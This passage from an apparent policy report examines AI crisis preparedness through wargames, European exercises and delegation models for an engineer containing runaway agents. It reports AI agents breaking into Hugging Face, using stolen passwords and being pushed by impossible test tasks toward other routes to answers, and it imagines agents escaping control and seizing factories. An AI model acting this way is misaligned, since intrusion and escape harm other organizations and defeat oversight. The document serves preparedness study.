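| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | AI agents attack infrastructure |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Report published April 2026 | A virus designed with AI causes a pandemic |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | China exploits anger about AI, then attacks AI facilities |
| Five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Remote Control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Various failures of economic, social and technical control |
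| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | AI displaces workers and disrupts the economy |

The last two rows both include the Business and Civil Society scenario, so adding up the column would count some games twice. The true total is between 47 and 73.

The Robot Insurgency games are the closest to an AI crisis as defined here. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which players acted as the senior members of the National Security Council. The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. After they advised the president, the game moved forward a week, and they learned that AI agents had acted on their own, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

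The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted a forceful response that would also deter it from moving against Taiwan. If AI agents had escaped control, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not easily mobilize against China while asking for its help. Some measures made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that agents might have compromised, but players needed to know the culprit before they could do much else.

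| What players could not do | What they asked for |
|---|---|
| Tell who had launched the attack, or whether it was an accident | Rapid analysis of AI models, and a way to trace agents to their owner |
| Switch off only the dangerous systems | A list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, and shutdown plans agreed with companies |
| Count on telephones and ordinary networks | Secure communications, and backups for finance, food and health care |
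| Work out what a silent AI agent wanted | Study of such agents' motives, and rules for engaging them |
| Bring in other governments quickly | Diplomatic plans, including a private channel to China |

The players knew that most AI specialists work for private companies, so they thought the government might need a partnership with developers to analyse a model in time. They also lacked knowledge one might expect officials to have. When they wanted to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, they did not know what to disconnect first and relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In two games, players discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines.

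In July, officials faced a smaller version of the same problem when the FBI heard about a break-in at Hugging Face before anyone knew that the intruders were an American company's agents. It took nine days from the start of the break-in to trace them, two days longer than in the game.

RAND's other games suggest something similar. The 119 people who played the biological scenario in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) gave the highest priority to better surveillance and early warning of outbreaks. Players in the Societal Warfare games, which *Infinite Potential* also covers, struggled to identify who was behind a campaign in time to respond. They noticed that state and local officials might face it first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The report on the economic games (also in *Infinite Potential*) recommends that the government learn to evaluate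 frontier models itself and stop relying on developers' reports.

### What a two-hour game can measure

These are opinions about what would help, from a mixed group of people. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency games, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organizations. Eleven of the officials played in the same session, while another session had one official and eleven analysts. Smith and colleagues list nobody from an AI company. The Societal Warfare games included law students. If such players lacked knowledge, that doesn't prove that the real National Security Council, with its staff and intelligence agencies, would lack it too.

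The games also lasted only two hours and had an average of between 12 and 13 players, so each player had less than ten minutes to speak, even before subtracting time for briefings. Nobody had to carry out a decision or discover that it had failed. RAND's note-takers recorded what players discussed and which capabilities this implied, but did not score the quality of the advice. RAND is open about using the games to find out which problems deserve preparation, and a variety of players helps with that.

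RAND could turn its games into a measure of judgment with a few changes. The organizers could choose the culprit beforehand, vary it from game to game and give players realistic but incomplete evidence. With three possible culprits, groups that guessed at random would be right about a third of the time. They would get seven or more out of ten right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence of skill. Organizers could also record how sure each group was and how long it took. RAND already plans to rerun the Robot Insurgency scenario with players who can, for instance, identify an attacker quickly. If those players did no better, the government would know that faster analysis is not enough.

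### Other exercises for governments

In June 2024, the US government held its first exercise with companies on an AI security incident. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 experts for four hours in Reston, Virginia. It held a second exercise in San Francisco that September and published a guide to voluntary information sharing in January 2025. Unlike RAND's early games, these exercises brought officials and company staff together. But they dealt with attacks on systems that use AI, when few people expected a developer's own agents to be the attackers.

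More recently, senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have practised handling an AI crisis in table-top exercises, one in each country (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played a cabinet whose government had financed the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

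The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. They could not reliably evaluate the model, so they had to depend on its developer's account, which might be biased. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that their government had backed the wrong company. American officials could face a similar conflict, since the government wants its AI companies to stay ahead of China's.

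Shamir and colleagues say participants wanted agreed thresholds, a review of the country's weak points, independent technical staff and more regular information from developers. They thought public funding and government contracts could give them leverage to obtain it. Because the participants were senior officials, their difficulties are better evidence of how prepared real decision-makers are than those of a mixed group would be. The exercise shares the main limit of RAND's American games, which is that nobody measured whether the officials made better decisions afterwards.

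### Who would know what

In a real crisis, most of the necessary knowledge would exist somewhere, but no group would have all of it.

| Question | Who is best placed to answer | What they might lack |
|---|---|---|
| What can these agents do next? | The developer's researchers | Access, if the model is secret even inside the company |
| Are the safeguards really broken? | AISI, CAISI and private testers | Time, and experience with unreleased models |
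| What can people safely switch off? | Companies that run power, water and networks | A view of how their systems depend on each other |
| Who may order it, and under what law? | Government lawyers | An agreed definition of the emergency |
| Who is behind the attack? | Intelligence agencies and the victim | The developer's logs |

A researcher can also know how a model performs and still be wrong about what it will do when it gets stuck. OpenAI's researchers had built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, yet the company says the attack happened partly because some of its test tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which pushed the agents towards other ways of getting the answer.

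Legal knowledge is not enough if officials don't understand the system they are regulating. The June ban on foreign users, for example, became a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign.

### How far each group's judgment can be relied on

Duty staff at frontier developers have the technical skill to contain agents once they know what is happening. The July attack gives little reason to trust their judgment in unfamiliar situations, at least at OpenAI, and the other large developers have released even less information about theirs. It would be reasonable to let an engineer stop a run on her own, because a mistaken stop wastes computation and somebody can restart the run later. Her decision to continue after a serious alert deserves a second opinion, since nobody can undo an attack on another company.

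Company leaders are preparing for hostile politicians and an angry public. They may be equally ready to decide within an hour whether to shut down a service, but they have given outsiders little reason to think so, although an independent examiner could test this in an afternoon.

AISI and CAISI have the best claim to demonstrated competence, within their speciality. An official should trust them over a rival company's chief executive on whether a safeguard has failed. AISI seems to have more capacity than CAISI to advise quickly. Neither institute has shown that it can direct the response to an emergency, and their testers' skill with released models may not extend to a secret research model that has already escaped.

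Senior officials can judge what the law allows, how other governments may react and how much disruption the public will accept. But they are not yet prepared to judge a technical warning on their own. The American decision in June suggests this, and senior officials in the European exercises found they had no independent way to assess what a developer told them.

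## How the three conditions combine, and what can replace a missing one

An organization that insisted on complete trust, shared understanding and competence would never delegate anything. A director is more likely to have a skilled engineer whose priorities he doubts, or a loyal one who has never handled an emergency. He needs a way to judge whether strength in one condition makes up for weakness in another, and a fallback if it doesn't.

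### A model of when to delegate

Suppose the possible responses to the night engineer's alert lie on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (shut down every agent the company runs). One point on the scale is best, given the director's aims and what the agents are doing, but nobody knows exactly where it is. The loss from a response is the square of its distance from that point. Missing by 1 gives a loss of 1 and missing by 3 gives a loss of 9, so one large mistake is worse than several small ones, which seems right for an emergency.

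If the engineer decides, she may miss because her aims differ from the director's by a gap *b*, for instance if she cares more than he does about finishing her own project. She may also misjudge the situation. If her errors average zero whatever her aims are, her average loss is E[*b*²] + σs², where E[*b*²] is the average squared gap and σs² is the average squared error. A further loss, *m*, arises if she and her colleagues act on different understandings of the situation, as when she stops a run that the security team is still tracing.

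If the director decides, there is no gap, because the scale measures success by his aims. He still makes errors, with an average square of σc², and the company has to wait *t* hours for him at a cost of *c* an hour. He should delegate if

E[*b*²] + σs² + *m* < σc² + *ct*

| Term | Meaning | Related condition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[*b*²] | Average squared gap between her aims and his | Trust | 1 |
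| σs² | Average squared error in her judgment | Competence | 4 |
| *m* | Loss from acting on different pictures | Shared understanding | 2 |
| σc² | Average squared error in his judgment | His own competence | 4 |
| *ct* | Cost of waiting | None | 3 × 2 = 6 |

With these invented numbers, the loss from delegating is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 and the loss from waiting is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, so the director should delegate. If he could decide within half an hour, the loss from waiting would be 5.5 and he should keep the decision. The two losses are equal when the wait is one hour.

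Trust here means only confidence in the engineer's aims, which roughly covers benevolence and integrity in Mayer and colleagues' model. Ability is already part of σs², so if the director also counted it under trust, he would penalize an unskilled engineer twice.

### Why doubt counts even without bias

E[*b*²] equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gap, so a director who expects no bias on average can still have a good reason not to delegate. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance the engineer shares his aims exactly, a 10% chance she would go 5 points too far and a 10% chance she would stop 5 points short. The average gap is zero, but E[*b*²] is 0.2 × 25 = 5. The expected loss is 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 if he delegates now and 10 if he waits, so he should keep the decision.

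A known bias is easier to correct for. If the director knew that she always went 2 points too far, he could tell her to aim 2 points lower, but he can't give a useful instruction without knowing the direction of her bias. This is one reason why officials who are merely unsure of a company's motives may be as reluctant to rely on it as officials who know they disagree with it.

### How far one condition can make up for another

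The three terms on the left are added together, so an improvement in any of them helps. For the director who doubts the engineer's aims, they total 11, against 10 on the right. If training cut her typical error from 2 points to 1, σs² would fall from 4 to 1 and the total would fall to 8. If she and the security team completely shared a picture of the situation, *m* would fall to zero and the total to 9. Either change would be enough to favor delegating, even though he trusts her no more than before.

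But if E[*b*²] reached 10, even perfect skill and perfect communication would not justify delegating unless the wait became longer or more harmful. The same is true of the other two terms. The U.S. Army's claim that mission command "requires" all three conditions is too strong as a description of the model, but each condition has a minimum below which the other two can't make up for it.

That minimum depends on how much harm waiting would do. With E[*b*²] at 5, the director should still delegate if the company would have to wait more than two hours and 20 minutes for him. In a fast crisis, a superior may have to rely on people he would not ordinarily trust. Anyone who wants more power can abuse this argument by exaggerating the urgency.

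The engineer's competence also matters only relative to the director's. When a company introduces a new kind of model, her errors become larger, but so do his. Her inexperience justifies keeping the decision from her only if he would judge better. Managers can easily forget this, because they see their subordinates' mistakes more clearly than their own.

### Corrections from economics

Economists' research on delegation inside companies corrects the formula in several places. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who has the right to decide but lacks information will usually approve a better informed subordinate's proposal, because he might pick something worse himself. Urgency makes this more likely, because in their model a superior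 with little time investigates only briefly, and he approves without checking at all if he expects the subordinate's aims to be close enough to his own.

A director who keeps the decision may therefore add delay without preventing any mistakes. If the company waits two hours for him and he then approves whatever the engineer suggests, it loses 7 from her mistakes and 6 from the delay, for a total of 13. It would lose less by letting her act at once.

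A superior who keeps the decision also gives the subordinate less reason to investigate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, her expected reward for finding a good course of action shrinks in proportion to the chance that her superior will form his own view and overrule her. If she puts that chance at one half, her expected reward is halved. They suggest that a patient superior can protect initiative by building a reputation for overruling people only on important matters.

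Their analysis of communication is more worrying for relations between companies and governments. A subordinate whose aims are far from her superior's may withhold information, because a better informed superior is more likely to overrule her. So σc² depends partly on *b*. A company that distrusts officials will tell them less, and they will make worse decisions as a result. Distrust can therefore damage both options, and the formula does not capture this because it treats the terms as independent.

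Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a superior does better to delegate to a better informed subordinate than to ask for advice, if the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty. The formula gives a similar answer. If the engineer made no errors and understood the situation as everyone else did, and the director were available immediately, the director should delegate whenever E[*b*²] is less than σc².

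Dessein also finds that a superior who keeps a veto is usually worse off, unless the conflict is extreme, and that the superior sometimes does best to delegate to an intermediary. A safety institute might be that intermediary, since a developer and a government could each accept a decision from it that they would not accept from each other.

These results can change if the superior doesn't know how biased the subordinate is. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, show that he may then do better to keep control and ask for advice. *Accept or Reject* credits Ottaviani (2000) with a similar finding. Keeping control can be better partly because E[*b*²] includes the variance of the bias. A director who asks for advice can discount it if he finds it suspicious, which he can't do once the engineer has acted. In the standard version of these models, asking for advice has no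 drawback, but in a crisis the agents keep working while people talk.

### When coordination matters most

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) argue in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* that a large *m*, as when several teams have to act together, doesn't necessarily mean a superior should take over. They model a company with two divisions, whose managers each know their own local conditions and care more about their division's profits than about the company's. The managers can either talk to each other and decide separately, or report to a headquarters that decides for both.

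As coordination becomes more important, each manager expects headquarters to impose a compromise and exaggerates his own case to shift it in his favour. Reports to headquarters become less informative as a result. Managers who decide for themselves have the opposite incentive. Each will suffer if their decisions clash, so they listen to each other more carefully. Headquarters still receives better information than the managers give each other, but the difference shrinks to nothing. If the managers' interests are close enough, leaving the decisions to them can work better even when coordination is extremely important.

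Alfred Sloan relied on something like this at General Motors. In 1923 he set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas and settle differences, while the division managers kept their authority.

The engineer and the security team are well placed to coordinate this way, because they work for the same company and both want the agents contained. Suppose a five-minute call would lower *m* from 2 to 0.5. If delay adds losses of 3 an hour, the call adds 0.25, so it is worth making, but waiting two hours for the director is not worthwhile. Her instructions should therefore treat telling a neighbouring team separately from asking permission.

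Rival AI companies are further from meeting the condition in Alonso and colleagues' model. Each would suffer from an uncontrolled attack, so they have a reason to listen to each other, but each may also profit if a rival has to withdraw a product.

### What the formula still omits

The largest omission is upward trust, which here means the engineer's trust in the director. The director may conclude that the engineer should decide, but she won't use her authority if she expects him to abandon her after a mistake. He has to check separately whether she trusts him to support her.

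A good average can also include a rare disaster. Suppose the engineer makes no error in 99 cases out of 100 and misses by 10 points in the other. Her σs² is only 1, but the one bad case might be impossible to repair. For irreversible actions, the director should consider the worst plausible error as well as the average.

Nobody can measure these terms precisely enough to settle a close case, and 7 against 10 should not persuade anyone who disputes the inputs. But a director can often tell which term is largest, so he can avoid remedies that won't help much, such as more liaison meetings when he mainly doubts the engineer's skill, or another technical exam when he mainly doubts her aims.

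### Levels of control

The U.S. Army tells commanders to allow subordinates as much freedom as acceptable risk permits, and to keep reassessing how tightly to control them. It gives no formula for this, but asks commanders to consider unit cohesion, the need to synchronize with others, risk, and legal and ethical ambiguity, as well as training, trust and shared understanding.

This guidance is closer to the model than the Army's claim that all three conditions are required. A commander can still delegate something to a poorly trained unit by controlling it more closely and giving it either fewer tasks or more resources, which the Army says include information and time.

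The right level of control also changes during an operation. The Army expects tighter control when units have to breach an obstacle or cross a river together, and looser control in a pursuit, where opportunities appear and vanish quickly. The advice on tighter control seems to conflict with Alonso and colleagues' result, but the managers they study can talk before they act. Units crossing a river may not have time to talk, and in that case a plan made beforehand by one headquarters is safer. Even under tight control, the Army expects disciplined initiative.

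An AI company could use three levels of control.

| Level | What the engineer may do | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | Report, and wait for an order | The director can decide within minutes, or the action is irreversible |
| Intermediate | Say what she will do, then do it after ten minutes unless he objects | He is usually reachable but may be slow |
| Loose | Act, then report | Harm is spreading quickly, and others can correct a mistake |

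In the example, the ten-minute wait at the intermediate level would add a loss of 0.5. The wait is worthwhile if the director sometimes knows something important, such as that the security team is watching the agents, but not if he never answers at night. Dessein's result on vetoes is a reason not to choose this level by default, though a veto that expires after ten minutes is weaker than the one he studied.

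Legal ambiguity in AI companies deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of speed. The engineer can stop her own company's agents with little legal doubt. If they have left stolen passwords on another firm's server, she may want to log in and delete them, but that might legally count as another intrusion. The company could give her wide discretion on its own systems while tightly restricting what she does on anyone else's.

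It should also choose the level before the emergency. If the director has to decide at 3 a.m. how much he trusts her, she has to wait for him anyway.

### What organizations do in real crises

*Crisis Decision Making* (1993), by Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin, concluded that centralized decision-making, which many people expect of governments in a crisis, was only one of several patterns. In some crises, people lower down made the important decisions. In others, informal groups replaced the official structure, or leaders avoided deciding at all.

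Their argument relies on case studies, so it can't show how common each pattern is. But it is a useful warning to anyone writing a crisis plan that the minister or chief executive formally in charge may not be the person who decides. Aghion and Tirole's distinction helps explain why, since leaders can take formal control of a crisis while the specialists who brief them keep most of the real control.

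American emergency services have tried to solve the lack of a common superior. Californian firefighters developed the incident command system in the 1970s, after fire services struggled to work together on large wildfires. Organizations responding to an emergency join a single temporary hierarchy with standard roles, then return to their own chains of command afterwards. The system later spread to most American emergency response.

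Donald Moynihan's *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2009) examines how the Incident Command System worked in several emergencies, including Hurricane Katrina. Although the system looks like a hierarchy, the participants were still separate organizations. They shared authority and sometimes fought over it, and trust had to supplement the formal controls. People who had worked together before found the system easier to use than people who first met while using it.

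An incident command system for AI would be worth having, but it would not remove the need for trust. A developer, a cloud company and a safety institute could agree beforehand who leads each part of a response, but if the developer's staff thought the leader was using the crisis to help a competitor, they could still follow instructions slowly or leave things out of their reports. The system would work best for people who are already willing to cooperate and mainly need to know who does what.

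### Substitutes for a missing condition

An organization that can't build trust, shared understanding or competence in time can sometimes reduce its need for whichever is missing. Four ways of doing this are particularly relevant to an AI crisis.

| Arrangement | What it mainly replaces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow authority | Trust in the subordinate's aims, and some competence | The crisis needs a larger action, or the permitted one is hard to undo |
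| Pre-agreed triggers | Judgment under pressure | False alarms, or an event that nobody foresaw |
| Precommitment among companies | Knowledge of what others will do | Companies file plans that they can't or won't carry out |
| Dormant agreements | Time to negotiate, and a common superior | Nobody activates them, or they suit a different crisis |

### Narrow authority for reversible acts

A superior who doubts a subordinate's aims can let her decide within limits. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* analyses a superior who doesn't know what his subordinate wants and can't pay her to reveal it. If large departures from what he wants hurt him much more than small ones, his best policy is to give every subordinate the same discretion, up to a cap.

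Suppose that in the model there is a 20% chance that the engineer's aims would lead her to miss the best response by 5 points, so that E[*b*²] is 5. If a cap keeps her aims from causing an error of more than 2 points, E[*b*²] falls to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The expected loss from delegating is then 6.8, and the director can let her decide even though he trusts her no more than before.

The cap causes extra losses when an emergency needs a larger action than it allows. If that happens one time in ten and adds a loss of 16 each time, the average extra loss is 1.6. The average loss from delegating is then 8.4, which is still less than the 10 from waiting. If it happened one time in four, the extra loss would average 4, bringing the total to 10.8, and the director should wait or raise the cap.

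Reversibility is a sensible basis for the limit, because someone can correct a reversible mistake later. Suppose the engineer can pause a run and save its state instead of ending it, which cuts the loss from any mistake to a quarter, whether she or the director decides. Her side of the formula falls from 7 to 1.75 and the director's error from 4 to 1, but the agents do as much harm as before while she waits for permission. She should now act without him if he would take more than 15 minutes to respond, whereas before the threshold was an hour.

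Some actions are harder to undo than they look. A pause may warn whoever is controlling the agents, or interrupt a trace that the security team can't resume. Pausing a service that hospitals use could harm people within minutes. The company should therefore run an exercise to test whether staff can undo each permitted action.

Reversibility also depends on the alternative. If agents are inside someone else's network, carrying on may be the least reversible option available, even though people tend to regard it as the cautious choice because it seems to change nothing.

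### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a rule that people write in advance so they can apply it when they have no time to think. For example, a company could decide to cut any agent's outside connections as soon as it uses a password it was never given. The engineer then needs less judgment, and the security team knows what will happen.

Frontier developers already use triggers, but mostly for decisions about how to develop and release models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes policies in which developers promise to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025 uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or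 release.

Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery phases. Zhang and colleagues place these safety policies in the first two phases, and compare them to building codes that prevent fires rather than to fire escapes. China also has official guidelines that sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend steps for response and recovery.

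A capability threshold does little to help the engineer during the night. The model passed its tests months ago, and she needs to know which actions by its agents should lead her to stop them. Her trigger should therefore be something the agents do, such as crossing a network boundary.

Governments could use triggers too. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly, restrict a system temporarily and contact other governments. It also recommends judicial limits and strict transparency, since a government could otherwise use a minor incident as an excuse to take control of a company.

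Developers can also build triggers into the technology. The paper distinguishes "circuit breakers", which redirect a model when it starts to produce certain dangerous outputs, from "kill switches", which pause or shut down the whole system. A circuit breaker interferes less with ordinary users, but it works only against outputs that its designers anticipated.

False alarms are the main practical difficulty. Suppose a company has 1,000 alerts, ten of which are real attacks. A trigger that catches nine of the ten and goes off in 5% of harmless cases will stop about 59 runs, about 50 of them unnecessarily, so staff will see it go wrong about six of every seven times it goes off. Yet if an unnecessary stop causes a loss of 1 and a missed attack causes a loss of 100, the trigger prevents losses of 900 and causes losses of about 50.

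The company would be right to keep it, but an engineer who has lost three nights' work may still press her manager to turn it off. False alarms would be more tolerable if each pause disrupted less work, which is a good reason to combine triggers with narrow, reversible action.

Triggers also fail when the crisis doesn't match the rule. In the model, they lower σs² for situations that somebody foresaw and may raise it for others, because staff come to treat the absence of an alarm as proof of safety. The company should tell the engineer that she may pause a run whether or not a trigger has gone off. A person should also decide whether to restart the run, since the trigger doesn't identify why the agents misbehaved.

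### Precommitment among companies

A company's trigger for acting doesn't specify what others should do. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies have put most of their effort into preventing disasters and little into coordinating a response if prevention fails. He gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself. It is unclear how dangerous that would be, and current policies have no explicit plan for it.

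He proposes a public register of responses to possible crises. It would work as follows:

- An independent panel chooses the scenarios.
- AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans that say what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
- The authority that runs the register looks for gaps and for plans that conflict.
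- Exercises and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need changing.

The scenarios could be widely available, while the plans stayed confidential among the participants.

This would mainly reduce *m*. If a cloud provider knows that a developer will ask it to isolate certain machines after a breakout, the two can sort out the technical and legal details beforehand. This might also reveal that two companies rely on the same small team of outside experts. Mengesha wants participants to explain their reasoning as well as their triggers, which would help others predict what they will do when a crisis falls slightly outside the plan.

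He cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When nobody knew how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Each doubted that the others would do their share. A register could remove some of the uncertainty about what other organizations will do, though it can't remove uncertainty about AI. The experimental result may not carry over from a game with fixed rules to companies that talk to each other and compete every day.

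Companies also have reasons to stay vague. A fixed trigger exposes their priorities, limits their managers and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators. Some may file impressive plans that they have no staff to carry out. To discourage this, Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with benefits such as public contracts, and requiring bonds that companies would lose if they failed to act.

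A bond works only if someone is likely to notice a broken promise. Suppose a company has posted a $100 million bond on its promise to pause a service after a certain kind of breakout, and the pause would cost it $50 million. If the chance of detection is 40%, the company expects to lose $40 million by breaking its promise, which is less than the pause would cost. If an embedded assessor raises the chance to 80%, the expected loss is $80 million and keeping the promise is cheaper. The bond replaces some trust in the company's aims, but everyone then has to trust the assessor.

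Even promises that are open and conditional, as Mengesha thinks they should be, can loosen safeguards. He notes that Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without those safeguards. Readers of such a plan should therefore check what would make the company weaken its safeguards, as well as what would make it strengthen them.

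He thinks a few willing companies could start with a set of scenarios, a reviewer and regular exercises, without waiting for a worldwide system. He warns that participants might mistake a filed plan for real preparation, so the exercises probably matter more than the register.

### Dormant agreements

Governments can negotiate an agreement before a crisis and leave it unused until they need it. Chatham House gives the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which committed countries to reduce their use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. The United States and others had a full draft ready years before there was enough political support, so negotiators could move faster when the support came.

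According to the paper, a dormant agreement needs three things to work. The draft should settle its scope, main duties and language. The agreement should be modular, so that governments can activate the parts that fit the crisis. The people who carry it out should be able to use existing enforcement bodies.

Drafting is easier in quiet times partly because governments don't have to commit to anything yet. They can agree on wording and leave the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty each gives up, until they decide whether to adopt the draft. As a result, these questions may still be unresolved when a crisis begins.

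A treaty can take years to come into force. The Kigali Amendment did so in 2019, more than two years after countries adopted it. A treaty draft might help governments make better rules in the months after an AI disaster, which is the main purpose of the Chatham House paper, but it would not help an engineer who has two hours to act.

In the first hours of a crisis, organizations need agreements they have already signed and can activate with a phone call. The paper notes that institutions can prepare protocols within their own mandates without waiting for a treaty. It also suggests giving safety institutes a formal role in crises and forming rapid-response teams among allied countries.

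For instance, a developer and AISI could sign a contract giving AISI staff access to a model's logs within an hour of a serious breakout. The contract could also settle confidentiality, legal protection and who pays. The developer would still have to trust AISI with its logs, but they would have dealt with most of their doubts beforehand, when either could still refuse to sign.

### The engineer's instructions

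A company that has only partial confidence in its night engineer could still give her useful authority. Her instructions might look like this:

- If an agent uses a password it was never given or reaches a system the company doesn't own, the network automatically cuts off the run's outside connections.
- She may pause any research run and save its state, whether or not the automatic rule has acted.
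- She calls the security team first, but doesn't wait more than five minutes for an answer.
- She needs the director's approval to delete a run, to shut down a service that customers use or to do anything on another organization's computers.
- She also needs it to restart a run after a serious alert.

These instructions rely less on her judgment where the company has foreseen the problem, and limit the damage she can do where it hasn't. The call to the security team deals with the risk that the two teams will undo each other's work. The director keeps the decisions that are hardest to reverse, and the company accepts that some of those will be slow. If a service used by customers is causing harm and he doesn't answer, she will need the name of a deputy who is authorized to decide in his place.

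If she pauses a run needlessly, the written instructions give her a rule to cite, but they don't replace the director's promise to support her.

Her authority also covers only her company's network. If the agents in her logs belong to another developer, she can block them and call its duty officer, but she can't shut them down. How soon they stop will depend on whether the other company has already decided how to respond to a night-time call from a competitor's engineer.
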